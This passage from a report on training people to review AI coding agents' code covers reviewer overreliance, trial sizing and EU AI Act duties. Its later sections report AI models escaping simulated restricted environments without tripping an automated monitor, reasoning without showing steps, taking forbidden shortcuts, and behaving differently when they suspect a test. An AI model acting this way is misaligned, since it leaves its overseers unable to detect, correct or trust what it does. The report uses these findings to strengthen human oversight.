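A company that measured only commission errors would think all three had worked equally well. Reviewers who are generally suspicious reject more and check more in every region, including the routine edits. The extra checking also takes more time than it saves. Fully checking 85% of routine edits instead of 20% adds 182 minutes of checking per 100 changes and saves about 55 minutes by catching more errors.

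Suspicion is harder to detect in trainees who apply it to only two regions. They have learned that upgrades and concurrency changes often fail, so they reject more of them but check no more than before. Their overall rejection rate rises only a little because those regions are a small part of the work. The final test pairs each failure with a correct change from the same region, since wrongly rejecting the correct change exposes the problem.

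The trial should therefore treat underreliance and review time as outcomes that can count against the sequence. A rise in underreliance may be real even if it isn't statistically significant. With 199 people per group and a normal rejection rate of 15%, the trial could reliably rule out only rises of about nine percentage points or more in rejections of that one right change. The designer should decide before the trial how large a rise would be unacceptable.

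Review time also needs to be recorded by region. A calibrated group might take longer overall than the guidance group and still be doing better, if it spends the extra time on upgrades and concurrency changes. Extra time spent on routine edits would mean the training had taught reviewers to scrutinize the wrong changes.

### What is harder with current agents

#### Long changes

Agents can now submit changes far longer than any practice case. If each of 20 routine edits independently has a 3% chance of being wrong, a pull request with all 20 has a 46% chance of containing at least one error. It may also include a few lines that affect concurrency, in a file the reviewer would otherwise skim. Trainees should learn to divide a long change into parts and decide which region each part belongs to.

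Practising on forty full-length changes, at 40 minutes each, would take almost 27 hours. Shorter cases take less time, but reviewers don't learn from them where to look in a long change or how to stay attentive through it, so the designer should include at least one long change in practice and another in the delayed test. Limiting the length of the agent's pull requests might help more than either kind of practice. The practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed gave more weight to whether a change was limited in size when judging AI-written code than when judging human-written code.

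#### Errors that reviewers can't recognise

The checking rule assumes that a check finds most errors. If reviewers find only 20% of concurrency errors, the threshold for checking rises from 10% to 40%. That equals the agent's error rate on concurrency changes, so a check no longer saves time on average, and the formula would favour approving the riskiest changes unchecked. More practice cases won't help reviewers whose checks can't reveal the fault, so it is better to get different evidence, such as a test that runs the code thousands of times under varied timing, or to send the change to a specialist.

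The training is also limited to failures that somebody has already found. If engineers missed an error in one of the agent's changes, the sequence will present that change as a success, and trainees will learn to approve others like it. Measurements will then understate overreliance, and reviewers who reject the change will appear to have made a mistake.

The agent's written reasoning may also help reviewers less than before. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article about the tests on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The hardest problems that earlier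 models could solve this way would take the student about six minutes. A trainee who learns to look for mistakes in the agent's reasoning may find that it leaves out the important steps.

A sequence built from ordinary bugs gives reviewers no practice with an agent that is deliberately trying to get past them. According to 凤凰网, AISI asked models to break out of simulated restricted environments while an automated monitor watched their actions. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Because the monitor was automated, these tests don't show how often a person would miss such actions.

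#### Disputed answers

Experienced engineers can disagree about whether a change is right, for example when it does what the request said but not what the user needed, or works now but makes later changes harder. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied how AI reviewers handle plausible but wrong code, using 90 changes. AI agents labeled the changes by applying written rules, and the three authors each checked 30. Both agents and co-authors proposed corrections, and the first author ruled on each one, so some labels depended on one person's decision even with written rules.

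Wrong labels make a trial much less sensitive. Suppose one in ten of the items labeled as failures in the final test is correct, and trainees approve 90% of those. A real fall in commission errors from 20% to 10% would then look like a fall from 27% to 18%, and detecting it would take about 337 people per group instead of 199.

For scored cases, the designer could require either a test that demonstrates the fault or the same verdict from two engineers working independently. This makes the labels more reliable, but it excludes disputed changes, which are often the hard ones, so the scored cases are easier than real work. Trainees could discuss a few disputed changes without being scored, and learn when to ask a colleague instead of approving or rejecting a change themselves.

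#### Agents that suspect a test

Practice cases can mislead reviewers if the agent behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. 凤凰网 reports that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, though this doesn't mean that its behaviour changed. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how awareness of a test changed the model's behaviour, even though the company judged that it had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for the model.

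peralice tried to measure such a change in Fable 5.2. In a task built to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut, the model took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% and 53%). This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and its author calls it very tentative. But if a company's agent behaved the same way, ten practice changes from tasks that it recognised as tests would contain an average of 0.7 shortcuts, compared with 3.4 from tasks that it took for real work. Trainees would conclude that shortcuts are rare.

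Changes saved from ordinary work avoid most of this problem, because the agent wrote them before anyone chose them for training reviewers. A new version of the agent has no saved changes yet. The company can run it on old tasks to find regions where it has become less reliable, but should treat those results as provisional until engineers have tested a random sample of the new version's real work.

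### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for overseers between a system's provider and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to interpret outputs correctly and, as mentioned earlier, to be aware of automation bias. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

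Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). Deployers must usually also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and those logs could supply practice cases. Neither article specifies how many failures a trainee must see or what score counts as competent.

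These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it writes code, so the company in this example may never fall under Articles 14 and 26.

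Under the amended Article 4, every deployer has a milder duty to take measures to support the development of AI literacy among its staff. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the article previously required organisations to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak standard for any of these duties. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. A warning also didn't keep Skitka's students from relying too much on their aid. For a deployer that has to show its overseers are competent, results from the final and delayed tests would be better evidence than a record of course attendance.
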